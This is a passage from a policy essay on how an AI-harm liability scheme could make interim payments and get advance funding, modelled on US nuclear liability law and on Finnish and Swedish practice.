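Merck's insurance dispute over a single cyberattack took six and a half years to settle. A deployer that lost $10 million in loss B might not survive that long. Even if it did, $10 million paid after six years would be worth about $6.3 million today, at the 8% return used earlier. Paying half at once and half after six years would raise that value to about $8.2 million and give the deployer $5 million to pay its staff and suppliers in the meantime.

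American nuclear law has had a rule for this since 1966. Once a court finds that an accident may cost more than the liability limit, payments can reach 15% of the limit without further court approval. Payments beyond that require either an approved plan or the court's finding that they won't interfere with one. In the illustrative scheme, 15% of the $100 billion cap is $15 billion, which would cover half of each claim in loss B but only 5% of each claim in loss C.

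A more generous rule, such as paying half of every claim, would cost $150 billion in loss C. That is more than the whole scheme can pay, so the government would have to take money back from victims or find more. Officials therefore need an early estimate of total claims, and they should start with a low percentage. Finland's financial regulator can set a provisional percentage when it expects a shortage, and Sweden pays in instalments. Both approaches let the percentage rise as the estimate improves.

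The scheme would also need cash before the industry layer had collected it. When reactor owners' capped yearly payments are too small to cover claims, the U.S. Code requires the NRC to ask Congress for an advance or, if Congress has already approved borrowing, to borrow from the Treasury. The owners' later payments repay the money with interest. For AI, Congress could authorise the $15 billion advance when it created the scheme, so that victims wouldn't depend on a vote during a crisis. The Treasury would carry the risk that developers never repaid it.

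An advance would cover none of the $200 billion of loss C above the cap. For nuclear accidents beyond the limit, the U.S. Code commits Congress to whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation", and the President has 90 days after a court's finding to send Congress an estimate of the damage. Congress may also raise the money from reactor owners. Under an AI law with the same clause, Congress could tax the surviving developers a second time for a disaster they hadn't caused, after each had paid $3 billion or more into the industry layer.
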